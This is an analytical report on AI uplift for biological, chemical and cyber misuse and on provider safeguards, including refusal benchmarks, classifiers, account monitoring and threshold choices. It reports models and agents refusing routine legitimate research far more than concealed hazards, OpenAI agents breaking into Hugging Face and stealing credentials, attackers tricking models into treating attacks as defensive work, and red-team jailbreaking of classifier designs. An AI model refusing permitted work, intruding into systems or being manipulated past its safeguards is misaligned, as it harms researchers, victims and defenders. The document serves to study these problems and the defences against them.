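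Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, a newer model, describes planning exercises. In one, scientists with PhDs in other fields planned a chemical attack, and those with the model did significantly better than a group with only the internet. In a biological version, five teams of three reported moderate to high help with most steps, but least with obtaining and producing the agent. Reviewers who examined the plans closely found a critical gap in every one. Anthropic calls these participants non-experts, but a person with a PhD in a neighbouring field is much closer to the trained individual of the previous section than to a novice.

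### What a model adds to an expert

Much of the evidence about experts comes from tests that experts take without a model's help. On the virology test, o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models. Mythos 5 scored 0.56 on its own, against an expert average of 0.221. The expert average looks low partly because of strict marking, which requires the person to pick out every true statement from a list of four to ten.

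These scores measure how well a model does alone, and a person using it may not do as well. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices using models often did worse than the models did alone, apparently because the novices didn't know when to trust the models' answers. An expert should be better at spotting a wrong answer but also needs less help, since someone who has worked on a virus for ten years may already know how to solve the problems that come up in their laboratory.

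Another set of tests concerns specialised biological software, such as programs that design proteins. These programs normally take training to use, so an AI agent that could operate them might give a biologist the skills of a computational colleague. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents at RAND, an American research organisation. When asked which program performs a given function, many of the agents chose correctly about 80% of the time. They did worse when the question described a realistic research problem and they had to work out what it required.

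The researchers then had the agents run two programs, one that predicts whether a changed virus would escape immunity and one that designs proteins. Most of the agents succeeded only some of the time, and their failures often came from mishandling data. Lee and colleagues imitated more knowledgeable users by adding progressively more biological detail to the instructions, but this didn't consistently improve the results. A biologist might therefore not know what to tell an agent to make it succeed. But no biologist took part, so the study can't show how quickly one would learn what to tell it, or how often a person watching the agent would catch its mistakes.

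Studies that include trained people suggest that they benefit, at least on written tasks. When OpenAI tested GPT-4 in 2024 with 50 PhD biologists and 50 students, the accuracy of answers rose by 0.88 points out of 10 for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, but neither gain was statistically significant. In tests that Anthropic reported in 2026 for its Mythos Preview model, PhD-level biologists scored 0.64 with a model and 0.37 with the internet alone, a statistically significant difference, but reviewers didn't consider even the best plans fully workable.

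Anthropic ran the crop disease exercise with Mythos 5 before running the Mythos 5.1 version described earlier. Two of the three teams without a plant disease specialist outperformed all three teams that had one, and Anthropic concluded that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. With only six teams, that ranking is weak evidence. If the two kinds of team had been equally good, generalist teams would have taken the top two places about one time in five by chance, and in the later exercise the specialists scored slightly higher. The time saved is more striking. The teams finished in 16 hours, and graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. But no team did the exercise without AI, so the size of the saving depends on the graders' estimate.

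In the same system card, Anthropic stated that Mythos 5 without its safeguards can significantly help well-resourced threat actors, but judged that the model did not reach CB-2. These judgements are compatible because a model can save a capable team a great deal of time without replacing the rare expert that CB-2 describes. Reviewers said that Mythos 5 made expert research faster and broader. They also said that it tended to propose complicated designs over simple ones that were more likely to work, and that its protocols were superficial until an expert refined them. In the chemistry tests, people with more expertise benefited more from the model.

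The statement therefore rests on expert opinion and planning exercises. No published study appears to have measured how much a model helps trained biologists in the laboratory. Such a study would be the most useful experiment for anyone worried about experts, because they already have the manual skills whose absence held back the novices in Boston.

### Measuring uplift in cyberattacks

Tests can be more complete in computer security than in biology. Researchers can build a copy of a company's network, ask people to break into it and record how far they get. Nobody can run the biological equivalent, because a full test would mean making the weapon. Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's research on AI and biotechnology, says that the risk from start to finish is very hard to test in biology, and that researchers have to rely on snapshots of parts of the process.

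The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, commissioned RAND to run such a trial with people. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes how 157 participants of different skill levels attempted three complete attacks on practice systems between September 2025 and January 2026. Half could use AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

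Most of the differences in completed attacks were not statistically significant. On the easiest attack, access to AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical experience. Hardly anyone completed the two harder attacks, with or without AI, so they provide little evidence about uplift. The novices gained most on the first questions, and Aguirre and colleagues suggest that the models gave them enough basic skill or motivation to keep going. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, although this difference wasn't significant either.

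This trial left the models' safeguards on. Half of the participants with AI were refused at least once, and 40% of those had to try again three or more times before they got what they wanted. The results may therefore understate how much the same models would help someone using a copy without safeguards. They also predate the most capable models of 2026.

Even a precise measure of success may not give a precise measure of uplift. If a task is so hard that almost everyone fails, the two groups look alike, as they did in the Boston laboratory. Researchers can correct this more readily in computer security, because they can add easier attacks, reset the network and bring in new participants within days, while a biologist would have to wait weeks for another set of cells.

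The Institute also tests models without human participants on cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an AI agent tries to carry out an attack from beginning to end. Leaving people out is less of a drawback here than in biology, where a model that answers every virology question correctly still needs someone to do the laboratory work. An agent that can break into a realistic network by itself needs little from its user beyond a target, so its score is a fair guide to what a novice could do with it. However, a simulated network may be easier to attack than a real one, where defenders notice intruders and respond.

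Real cyberattacks also leave evidence, such as traces on victims' servers and the 832 malicious accounts that Anthropic studied. Biological attacks are so rare that researchers have no comparable record to check their trials against.

### What this means for the choice of threat model

The evidence from biology is a reason to give trained people more weight than they get in a threat model built around novices. The measured obstacle for novices was laboratory work, which specialists and government programmes have already overcome. Anthropic cites a 2026 US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain active biological and chemical weapons programmes, and argues that access to advanced models could accelerate them.

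Still, one trial that found no significant effect does not justify dropping the safeguards against novices. It tested models that are now more than a year old, and its result leaves room for a gain that would matter across many attempts. A gain in the laboratory does not translate directly into harm, however. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that if a future version of the Boston trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. This forecast is an opinion about an event with few precedents, but it implies that a result well above the Boston estimate should worry a developer.

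For cyberattacks, novices deserve more attention. RAND's trial found the largest gains among novices, although the evidence was limited. Agents also reduce the need for skill.

Guerra thinks a model's safeguards might stop a lone actor but would not by themselves slow a sophisticated state programme. For a developer choosing safeguards in biology, the lone specialist is probably the most useful person to plan around, since that person can do the laboratory work but has no institution to turn to when the model refuses.

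## Sorting knowledge by who has a legitimate need for it

A restriction strict enough to hinder hostile microbiologists will also hinder honest ones, who far outnumber them. A developer can limit that damage by sorting knowledge according to who has a legitimate need for it. A person has a legitimate need for knowledge if they can't reasonably pursue a lawful purpose without it. The developer then withholds the most hazardous knowledge from the public and gives some of it to the people whose work depends on it.

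The argument for restricting such knowledge is that hardly anyone needs it. A teenager curious about gene editing, a cook worried about botulism and a doctor treating a patient with anthrax all have questions that touch on dangerous biology, but none of them needs to know how to produce the organism. The people who do need something close to that mostly work in vaccine companies, public health laboratories and universities. Refusing everyone else does little harm, and it stops would-be misusers whose intentions the developer can't check.

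The argument's strength depends on the piece of knowledge. Suppose that 10,000 people a year ask a model about a laboratory procedure and one of them intends harm. If nine of the others need the answer for their work and the rest are only curious, a developer can refuse everyone and deal with the nine individually. If 3,000 need it, a blanket refusal disrupts a lot of research to stop one person, who may well find the procedure elsewhere.

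### People who need the knowledge but can't easily prove it

SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* names clinicians, students and educators among the people heavy refusal could hurt, but gives no figures. Nobody appears to have measured how much it hurts each group, so what follows is mostly inferred from what their work involves.

Most students need only textbook material, and a model that explains it adds almost no risk. Legitimate need is harder to verify when a graduate student starts a first research project and has to learn methods for handling viruses, because the student has no professional record yet. The supervisor or university would have to vouch for the student.

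Clinicians need to recognise and treat an illness, which rarely requires knowing how to make the agent that causes it. But some of their questions sound alarming. A poisons specialist who asks how much of a toxin is lethal may use the same words as a poisoner, and may need the answer within minutes.

The argument is weakest for people who do advanced work without a well-known institution behind them. A self-taught biologist in a community laboratory, a four-person company developing an antivenom and a virologist at a university the provider has never heard of may all need the same methods as a professor at Harvard. If access depends on credentials, they lose it because of where they work, whatever the value of their research. Waiving the credentials would let them in, but it would also admit the lone specialist described in the previous section. A rule based on affiliation can't reliably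 separate them, because the specialist's project has no institutional support either.

Some hazardous knowledge is also needed for ordinary work. Vaccine laboratories routinely grow viruses and measure how much virus a sample contains, and an attacker would have to do both. Similarly, security analysts take malicious software apart to see what it does. *HugginFace montre comment les garde-fous des LLM nuisent à leur utilité*, an article in the French technology outlet LeMagIT, suggests that recent versions of Claude Opus have become more restrictive about this work. One analyst told the outlet that Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, behaved as he had expected Opus to. That is one user's experience, but the task he describes is a normal part of defending a network.

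The claim that withholding knowledge does little harm is therefore plausible for a small core of knowledge and much less so for the material around it. Any practical scheme has to separate the two.

### BioTIER's three sets

BioTIER, which Marshall and colleagues at SecureBio released in July 2026, sets out a detailed scheme for sorting knowledge by who has a legitimate need for it. Fifteen specialists with PhDs wrote its 542 prompts by hand, and a prompt went in only if the reviewers agreed on it after three rounds of review. Each prompt belongs to a set with its own access rule.

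| Set | Prompts | What it covers | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | A narrow range of the most dangerous topics, such as obtaining live high-risk pathogens | Nobody, except vetted researchers who test safeguards |
| Biomedical dual-use research | 149 | Research methods with notable potential for misuse, such as general techniques for engineering viruses | Verified researchers with institutional oversight |
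| Related Biology | 144 | Harmless biology, and basic or widely known facts about risky subjects | Everyone |

Under this scheme, even a professor of virology can't get an answer to a prompt in the catastrophe set. Legitimate need matters mainly in the dual-use set, where a model should refuse an anonymous user but answer the same prompt from a verified vaccine researcher. Marshall and colleagues also tag prompts about Select Agents, the pathogens and toxins that the US government regulates most strictly, so that a provider can withhold answers to them even from verified researchers.

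The related biology set is harder for a model than its name suggests, because ten of its 24 themes cover subjects such as virology, biosafety and bioweapons, where a harmless question can contain the words a cautious filter would flag.

The scheme would be difficult to run, as its designers acknowledge. Researchers may share their credentials, institutions differ in how closely they supervise their staff, and an identity check doesn't reveal a person's intent. Trusted access programmes are the main attempt so far to deal with these problems.

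### What 52 models refused and answered

Marshall and colleagues ran every prompt ten times on each of 52 models. They counted a reply as a refusal if it left out the substance of what the user had asked for, even if it offered general background. They counted a reply with that substance as an answer, even if it was incomplete or came with warnings.

On the 398 prompts in the two hazardous sets, refusal rates ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Among open-weight models, OpenAI's GPT-oss 120B refused the most, at 47.1%, and GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused 33.4%. The open-weight figures probably overstate the protection, because users can remove refusals from an open-weight model.

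The models did much better on the related biology set. Most answered more than 98% of these harmless prompts, so over-refusal (refusing legitimate requests) was uncommon. The main exceptions were Claude models that also refused nearly all the hazardous prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3% of the harmless prompts and Claude Opus 4.7 answered 78.7%. Their mistakes were concentrated in the themes closest to the dangerous material.

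A model can refuse more hazardous prompts with little change in how it handles harmless ones. Between May and July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on hazardous prompts rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, as blocks in Google's service came to account for almost all of its refusals. Its score on the harmless prompts changed by no more than about two percentage points. Over the same period, GPT-5.5's refusal rate on the hazardous prompts fell from 67.2% to 52.3%, so a score can be out of date within weeks.

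One developer's refusals also do little to keep an answer from someone willing to try another model. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone usually answered 379 of the 398 hazardous prompts. In the catastrophe set, most models answered every prompt on one theme, which Marshall and colleagues don't name for safety reasons. But they didn't check whether the answers were correct, and a wrong answer may be of little use to an attacker. They also didn't try to trick the models, so a high refusal score doesn't mean a determined user would fail.

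The larger gap for the question of legitimate need is that every model was scored as if a member of the public were asking. Nobody posed as a verified researcher, so the results can't show whether a provider can give verified researchers the dual-use answers.

### Refusals during real research tasks

Scientists increasingly use models as agents that open files, run programs and carry out multi-step analyses. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) measures how often such agents refuse. It contains 61 routine tasks based on published research and 46 "red-team" tasks, which are fictional requests that resemble normal research but conceal a hazard.

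One routine task is to design small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, as a company developing an antivenom might. One red-team task is a request for help producing a protein. Nothing in the wording is suspicious, and the agent has to examine an attached file to discover that the protein is a toxin.

The researchers ran 16 configurations, each pairing a model from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or xAI with software that lets it act as an agent. Each agent refused between 7% and 74% of the routine, legitimate tasks and between 1% and 62% of the concealed hazards. Nearly every agent refused the legitimate tasks more often than the hazards.

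This probably happened because the safeguards were reacting to words. Routine tasks contained terms such as "pathogen" and "immune evasion", while the red-team tasks avoided obvious warning signs. Configurations that refused more of one kind also refused more of the other, with a correlation of 0.91, as one would expect if the same trigger caused both. Most refusals came from filters in the provider's service, before the model began reasoning about the task. For GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks and the model itself declined another 4%.

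Wintermute and colleagues also asked the agents to judge whether each task should go ahead, rather than carry it out. In this role, GPT-5.5 and the Grok models correctly rejected between 14.5% and 19.6% of the concealed hazards, compared with 13% when they were told to do the work. The improvement is small, and it was measured on few requests because the filters blocked so many.

A model that scores poorly on BioSecBench-Refusal may still recognize some hidden hazards. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on biosecurity tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused every attempt at a task that would have helped someone evade the safety checks on DNA orders, even though the task was worded to hide that purpose. The hazard may have been easier to infer from that request than from a data file.

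People at LatchBio and American Wetware created BioSecBench-Refusal, and at least some of them have a practical interest in fewer refusals. Patrick Boyle of American Wetware, a co-author, says in LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* that his daily experience using leading models for bioengineering is "one of frustration". This interest is a reason to look closely at which tasks are classed as routine, though it doesn't invalidate the measurements. Wintermute and colleagues say that the routine tasks aren't "perfectly safe" and that a developer could reasonably choose to refuse some of them.

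Refusals can also change which model is most useful to a biologist. In a later benchmark from LatchBio, Claude Opus 5 led on one measure of success with 50.3%, but when refusals counted as failures, Grok 4.6 came first with 44.1%.

### Why a raw refusal rate ranks models badly

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) shows why refusal rate alone is a poor measure of a model's safety. In May 2026, the study gave 19 models 141 requests for help with protein design, arranged in groups of three. The requests in each group describe the same task and differ only in the target protein, which comes from the human body, from a fairly dangerous pathogen such as the tuberculosis bacterium, or from a source in the highest risk category, which includes toxins and Select Agents.

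Because the task is the same for both proteins, a model that responds to biological risk should rarely refuse requests about the human protein and should refuse requests about the high-risk one more often. Weidener and colleagues measure this with a score called Youden's J, which is the refusal rate for the high-risk protein minus the rate for the human one. A model scores 0 if it refuses everything or nothing, and 1 if it refuses every high-risk request and no requests about the human protein.

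| Model | Overall refusal rate | Refused, human proteins | Refused, high-risk proteins | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.038 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100% | 0.234 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.0% | 33.3% | 100% | 0.667 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.787 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.8% | 3.8% | 17.0% | 0.132 |

A high refusal rate does not show that a model can tell dangerous requests from harmless ones. Kimi K2.6 has the highest rate of all 19 models, but it refuses almost everything, including requests about ordinary human proteins. Grok 4.20 ranks only seventh by refusal rate but is the best at distinguishing requests about high-risk proteins from harmless ones. Claude Opus 4.7 has a higher overall refusal rate than Opus 4.6, but Opus 4.6 already refused every request about a high-risk protein, so the increase came mostly from refusing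 harmless work.

Youden's J depends on a judgement too, because someone has to decide which requests a model ought to refuse. The high-risk requests in RefusalBench still have a legitimate research purpose. One asks for a protein that binds tightly to a bacterial toxin, which is how a treatment for the toxin might work. A provider that chose to help with such research would score badly.

Weidener and colleagues therefore calculated a second version of the score, replacing the high-risk requests with 15 that had an openly harmful aim. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 0.132 to 0.922, the second highest. The model refuses plainly malicious requests but mostly helps with research on dangerous targets. Whether that is good calibration or a serious gap depends on whether the user has a legitimate need, which neither version of the score takes into account.

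Counting only refusals also leaves out replies that fall between refusal and full help. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave hedged, partial help in 64.3% of its replies to the high-risk requests, and nobody has yet assessed how useful that help would be to an attacker.

Finally, a refusal rate describes a model's response to one set of prompts, so a single rate can be badly misleading. Kimi K2.6 refused less than 30% of BioTIER's hazardous prompts but 94.6% of the requests in RefusalBench, two-thirds of which concern human proteins or the middle category.

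### Why the tests disagree about over-refusal

BioTIER suggests that over-refusal is a minor problem, but BioSecBench-Refusal suggests that it is a large one. The results differ partly because the researchers tested different models. BioTIER's 52 models include many older, smaller and open-weight ones that refuse very little. All 16 configurations in BioSecBench-Refusal use recent models from four leading American companies, and half use Claude. Refusals in RefusalBench were also concentrated in a few models. Thirteen of its 19 models refused 6% or less of the requests about human proteins, and four of the other six were Claude models.

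The kind of request matters more, as GPT-5.5's results show.

| Test | What the legitimate requests are | Share that GPT-5.5 refused |
|---|---|---|
| BioTIER | Mostly short questions about harmless or widely known biology | About 2% or less |
| BioSecBench-Refusal | Multi-step analyses based on published research | About 44% |
| RefusalBench | Protein design for human targets | 57.9% |

A short conceptual question contains little that could trigger a filter. A research task contains more technical language, comes with data files and takes many steps, and a refusal at any step can end the whole task. A test made of short questions will therefore miss many of the refusals that working scientists encounter.

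The tests also differ on which requests a model should refuse. Some of BioSecBench-Refusal's routine tasks might belong in BioTIER's dual-use set, where Marshall and colleagues want a model to refuse the general public. The same refusal would then count as correct in BioTIER and as a hindrance to science in BioSecBench-Refusal. The two groups don't really contradict each other, because BioTIER's score assumes an anonymous user and the routine tasks describe what a working biologist does.

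Together, the results suggest that leading models seldom refuse a student's basic question but often refuse a professional's ordinary task. These refusals match legitimate need poorly, since the professional has the stronger claim to an answer.

### The Hugging Face responders

In July 2026, Hugging Face's security team had a legitimate need for dual-use knowledge but no time to argue its case. In the incident mentioned in the first section, OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, stolen credentials and moved between several internal systems over a weekend, leaving a log of more than 17,000 actions. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the team wanted AI models to read the log, reconstruct what had happened and separate real damage from decoys.

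The team first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked its requests, which contained large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code. The team then ran GLM 5.2 on its own machines and finished the analysis in hours, which it says would normally have taken days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials and the attackers' data inside the company.

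Hugging Face advises other defenders to have a capable model ready on their own hardware before an incident, but adds that its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, went further. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he told Fortune defenders need the same capabilities as attackers, and that open models let them work "without asking anyone's permission". Delangue has a commercial reason to say this because his business depends on open models, but the lockout happened regardless of his opinion.

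The case is strong evidence that safeguards can block a specialist whose need is urgent and genuine. It is weaker evidence of how often this happens or how much harm results, because Hugging Face had a good alternative and the staff and hardware to run a large model itself. A small company or a hospital under the same attack might have had neither the staff nor the hardware, and the refusal would then have harmed it more.

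Removing the safeguards would create a different problem. CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* notes that attackers in recent cases had tricked models into believing they were doing legitimate defensive work. If a model helped anyone who claimed to be responding to an incident, attackers would make that claim too, so the provider needs evidence from outside the conversation, such as the customer's identity.

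OpenAI said within days of the disclosure that it had brought Hugging Face into its trusted access programme. That solved the problem for one well-known company after the emergency. To help the next victim in time, the provider would have to verify the need in advance or within minutes.

But GLM 5.2, the model that helped the responders, refused only a third of BioTIER's hazardous prompts, and it is available to anyone on the same terms.

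### The H5N1 papers

Long before chatbots, biologists had tried to separate those who needed hazardous details from everyone else. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections but rarely passed from one person to another. The teams wanted to know whether it could evolve to spread easily between people. They submitted their papers to Science and Nature.

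In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, recommended that the journals publish the general findings but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. The government would find a way to give those details to scientists and health officials who needed them. Giving the public the redacted paper and verified specialists the full one was close to BioTIER's rule for dual-use research.

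In February 2012 the World Health Organization brought together flu researchers, health officials and others in Geneva, but they couldn't see how to put the plan into practice quickly. Nobody had settled who would hold the details, who would qualify to receive them or what conditions would apply. Many of the people with the strongest claim worked in countries where H5N1 was infecting birds and people, and they needed to know which genetic changes to look for. The list of recipients would have been long and international, and the details were unlikely to stay secret once hundreds of laboratories had them.

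The law was also an obstacle. US export rules generally don't cover openly published research but can apply to research that someone has restricted, so sending the missing pages to a foreign laboratory might have required a licence. Someone might also have obtained details held by a US agency through a freedom of information request.

Opinion about the risk also changed. Fouchier's revised paper made clear that the ferrets that caught his virus through the air had not died from it, and board members heard more about how the findings could help surveillance. In March 2012 the board voted unanimously to support full publication of Kawaoka's revised paper, and 12 to 6 to support full publication of Fouchier's. Both papers appeared in full within three months.

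The redaction plan therefore failed for two reasons. Nobody could find a workable way to share the details, and a majority came to think the details were less dangerous and more useful than they had first appeared. Only the first reason counts against sorting by legitimate need in general.

The provider of a closed model can avoid part of that difficulty, because it can answer one question at a time without sending anyone a complete document they could copy and pass on. But it still has to decide who qualifies, including people in countries and institutions it knows little about. The developer of an open-weight model is more like the two journals, which had to give every reader the same version.

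## Restricting use of a closed model with refusals, classifiers and monitoring

The provider of a closed model can check each question, the answer and the account behind them. According to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence*, an article on biological safeguards, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind use a combination of blocking suspicious requests, giving "safe" responses, monitoring accounts and vetting people who want advanced capabilities.

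### One request, from question to suspension

Suppose a user asks a closed model to help plan an experiment on how a virus evades the immune system. Companies arrange their safeguards differently, but six might apply to this request.

An input classifier scores the question before the model starts to answer. It can stop an openly dangerous request before the model writes any harmful text, but it can't assess what the answer would contain.

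If the question passes, the model responds as it was trained to. Unlike a classifier, it can shape the answer, for instance by explaining a principle and leaving out the procedure. It usually has access only to the current conversation.

An output classifier scores the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off partway. This catches a harmful answer to a question that looked innocent.

Account-level monitoring covers weeks of conversations. It can detect a series of blocked requests, a connection that hides the user's country, or a login shared by several unrelated people. But it often detects misuse only after the model has answered, when the provider can't take the answer back.

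Human reviewers can use information from outside the service. They can find out what an institution does, read a research plan as a whole and exchange information with other companies. But they are slow and expensive, so they can examine only a few cases.

Finally, the provider can warn the user, suspend the account or close it. Unlike blocking a single answer, a ban stops all further requests from the account. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) reported banning 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025. By July, it was reporting 11.4 million for the first half of 2026. These figures cover every kind of violation, so they are a poor measure of bans related to biology.

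### Refusal training and safe completions

Developers have usually shaped the model's own response through refusal training, which teaches it to answer harmless requests in full and refuse harmful ones. In the OpenAI paper *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) argue that this makes the model depend too much on how a request sounds. They asked o3, which OpenAI had trained this way, for the same calculations about igniting a firework material in two wordings. It answered fully when the request read like an engineering problem and refused when the request began "Tell me how to light".

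Their alternative, safe completions, judges the content of the answer. The model can answer in full, give general guidance without working details, or decline and suggest something else. During training, automated graders score each answer from 0 to 1 for safety and from 0 to 1 for helpfulness, and the model's reward is the product of the two:

Reward = helpfulness × safety

In an invented example, a detailed and dangerous recipe might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, so its reward is 1 × 0 = 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. An overview that explains the principle and refers the user to a qualified supervisor might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6, so training pushes the model towards the overview. If OpenAI added the scores instead of multiplying them, the recipe's reward would be 1, almost as much as the refusal's 1.1.

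Yuan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in whether they were trained on safe completions, and gave both 620 prompts related to biological risk. The models were about equally safe, but the one with safe-completion training scored roughly half a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. GPT-5, which uses the method, also made milder mistakes than o3. Of GPT-5's unsafe answers to these prompts, 14.7% carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. Other changes between the two models may explain some of that difference.

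AI graders did most of the scoring. Human reviewers agreed with them on a separate set of prompts about illicit behaviour, but Yuan and colleagues chose those reviewers for their record on general knowledge work, and judging virology answers requires a virologist. The study also graded each answer on its own, so it doesn't measure how much a patient user could assemble from many permitted overviews.

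Some later work keeps firm refusals but aims to make them more useful. *ALTSTEER* (2026) presents a method that adds an explanation and constructive alternatives to refusals without changing which requests the model refuses.

None of this helps if a filter stops the request before the model can respond, as happened with most of GPT-5.5's refusals of routine tasks in BioSecBench-Refusal.

### Constitutional classifiers

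Anthropic's constitutional classifiers take their name from a "constitution", a written set of rules about which content to allow and which to block. A language model writes example conversations that follow or break the rules, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper that introduced the method, notes that a developer can respond to a new threat model by changing the rules and generating new examples. The original system used one classifier for questions and another for answers. It increased the computation needed to run the model by 23% and refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic.

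*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version that checks each question and its answer together. The original checked them separately, so it could miss a harmful exchange in which each half seemed safe.

It also works in two steps to save money. First, a "probe" checks every conversation at almost no cost by doing a simple calculation on numbers the model already produces while it answers. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system combines their two scores. When the probe wrongly flags a conversation, the only result is usually a second check, so Anthropic can set a very low threshold for flagging.

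Cunningham and colleagues had people try to break four designs. They counted a vulnerability as high-risk if one technique extracted answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Design | Computing cost (original design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate question and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
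| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two steps, no probe | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two steps with a probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is the clearest result. The paper's summary overstates the improvement in false refusals by comparing the new rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design, its rate was only 0.073%, and two of the other designs had lower rates than the newest one.

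The evidence on robustness is promising but thin. If the newest design were no stronger than the oldest, testers would have been expected to find about four vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, but would still have had about a one-in-nine chance of finding one or none. In an estimated 1,736 hours of trying, no tester got the newest design to answer all eight questions in detail. Jailbreaks, techniques for getting past a model's safeguards, do still succeed. Outside experts fully broke the version of the two-step design that has no probe, although they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

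The refusal rate of 0.05%, or one in 2,000 requests, is an average over all traffic, most of which has nothing to do with biology, so a biologist may be refused more often. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe, used alone, flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the larger classifiers did.

### Why most flagged users are innocent

When malicious users are very rare, even an accurate classifier mostly flags innocent people. Suppose a service handles 10 million biology conversations a year, 10 of them malicious, and its classifier catches 95% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. It would flag about 50,000 innocent conversations a year and 9 or 10 malicious ones.

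The classifier will catch nine or ten of the malicious conversations. It will also block about 50,000 legitimate ones, or 0.5% of almost 10 million, so only about one in 5,000 flagged conversations will be malicious.

A flag is therefore weak evidence about the person who triggered it. It may justify withholding one answer, but it can't justify closing an account or calling the police. The provider also can't easily investigate every flag. Reviewing 50,000 flags at ten minutes each would take more than 8,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for about four people.

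Account-level information can narrow the search. Suppose that half of the malicious users hide their location, and that 1% of the wrongly flagged users do too. If reviewers examine only flagged users who hide their location, they have about 500 legitimate cases and five malicious ones. About one case in 100 is now malicious, and a small team could read them all. But reviewers would never look at the other half of the malicious users. A hidden location would also be a less useful signal if many honest researchers hid theirs because the service wasn't available in their country.

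### Choosing a threshold to fit the threat model

A classifier produces a score, and the provider chooses the score at which to block. A lower threshold catches more malicious conversations and blocks more legitimate ones. All three rows below use invented numbers, and the middle row repeats the example above.

| Setting | Malicious conversations caught, out of 10 | Legitimate conversations blocked | Extra legitimate blocks for each extra malicious conversation caught |
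|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 7 | 5,000 | About 700 |
| Middle | 9.5 | 50,000 | 18,000 |
| Strict | 9.9 | 500,000 | About 1.1 million |

Suppose each wrongly blocked conversation costs the user $10 in lost time. Moving from the loose setting to the middle one then costs $180,000 for each extra malicious conversation caught, and moving from the middle setting to the strict one costs about $11 million for each. If the provider is worried about novices and thinks each malicious conversation adds $1 million of expected harm, it should choose the middle setting. If it is worried about teams that could build something much worse and estimates that harm at $50 million, the strict setting is worth its cost.

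This calculation assumes the classifier catches both groups equally well, which is unlikely because experts can make a request look like ordinary research. To stop experts, a provider probably also has to make the classifier cover more subjects.

Anthropic's earlier biology classifier was aimed at novices and known weapons. It barely interfered with two researchers whom Anthropic later found using Claude to study venoms and redesign toxins. Their work on new compounds that could become either medicines or poisons was outside the classifier's scope.

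Fable 5 could help a more capable misuser, so Anthropic launched it in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked. Blocked questions went to a weaker Claude model, which made a false flag less disruptive than an outright refusal. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* cites Anthropic's statement that this rerouting happened in under 5% of sessions. That figure is an average, and a biologist would have run into the block constantly.

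Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which mainly concerns cybersecurity, explains why the company blocks requests that it knows are probably harmless. These requests form what the company calls a "safety margin". Someone who gets slightly past the classifier reaches only the material in this margin, and must get much further to reach anything dangerous.

On 7 August, Anthropic narrowed the margin for biology by rewriting the constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail and retraining the classifier. In its own tests, this cut the number of biology questions sent to the weaker model by about 85%. The change mostly helped people asking everyday health and educational questions. Professional biologists gained much less because Fable 5 still didn't answer questions about virology, toxicology or molecular design.

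Retraining a classifier can reduce both false alarms and missed harmful requests, whereas moving its threshold reduces one by increasing the other. Anthropic checked that the retrained version still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use requests, but didn't publish the share that the classifier missed.

### The accounts Anthropic banned

On 10 September 2026, Anthropic published the five cases behind the biology-related bans mentioned in the first section, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. The cases show that a classifier used alone can miss a lot, even when it blocks the right request.

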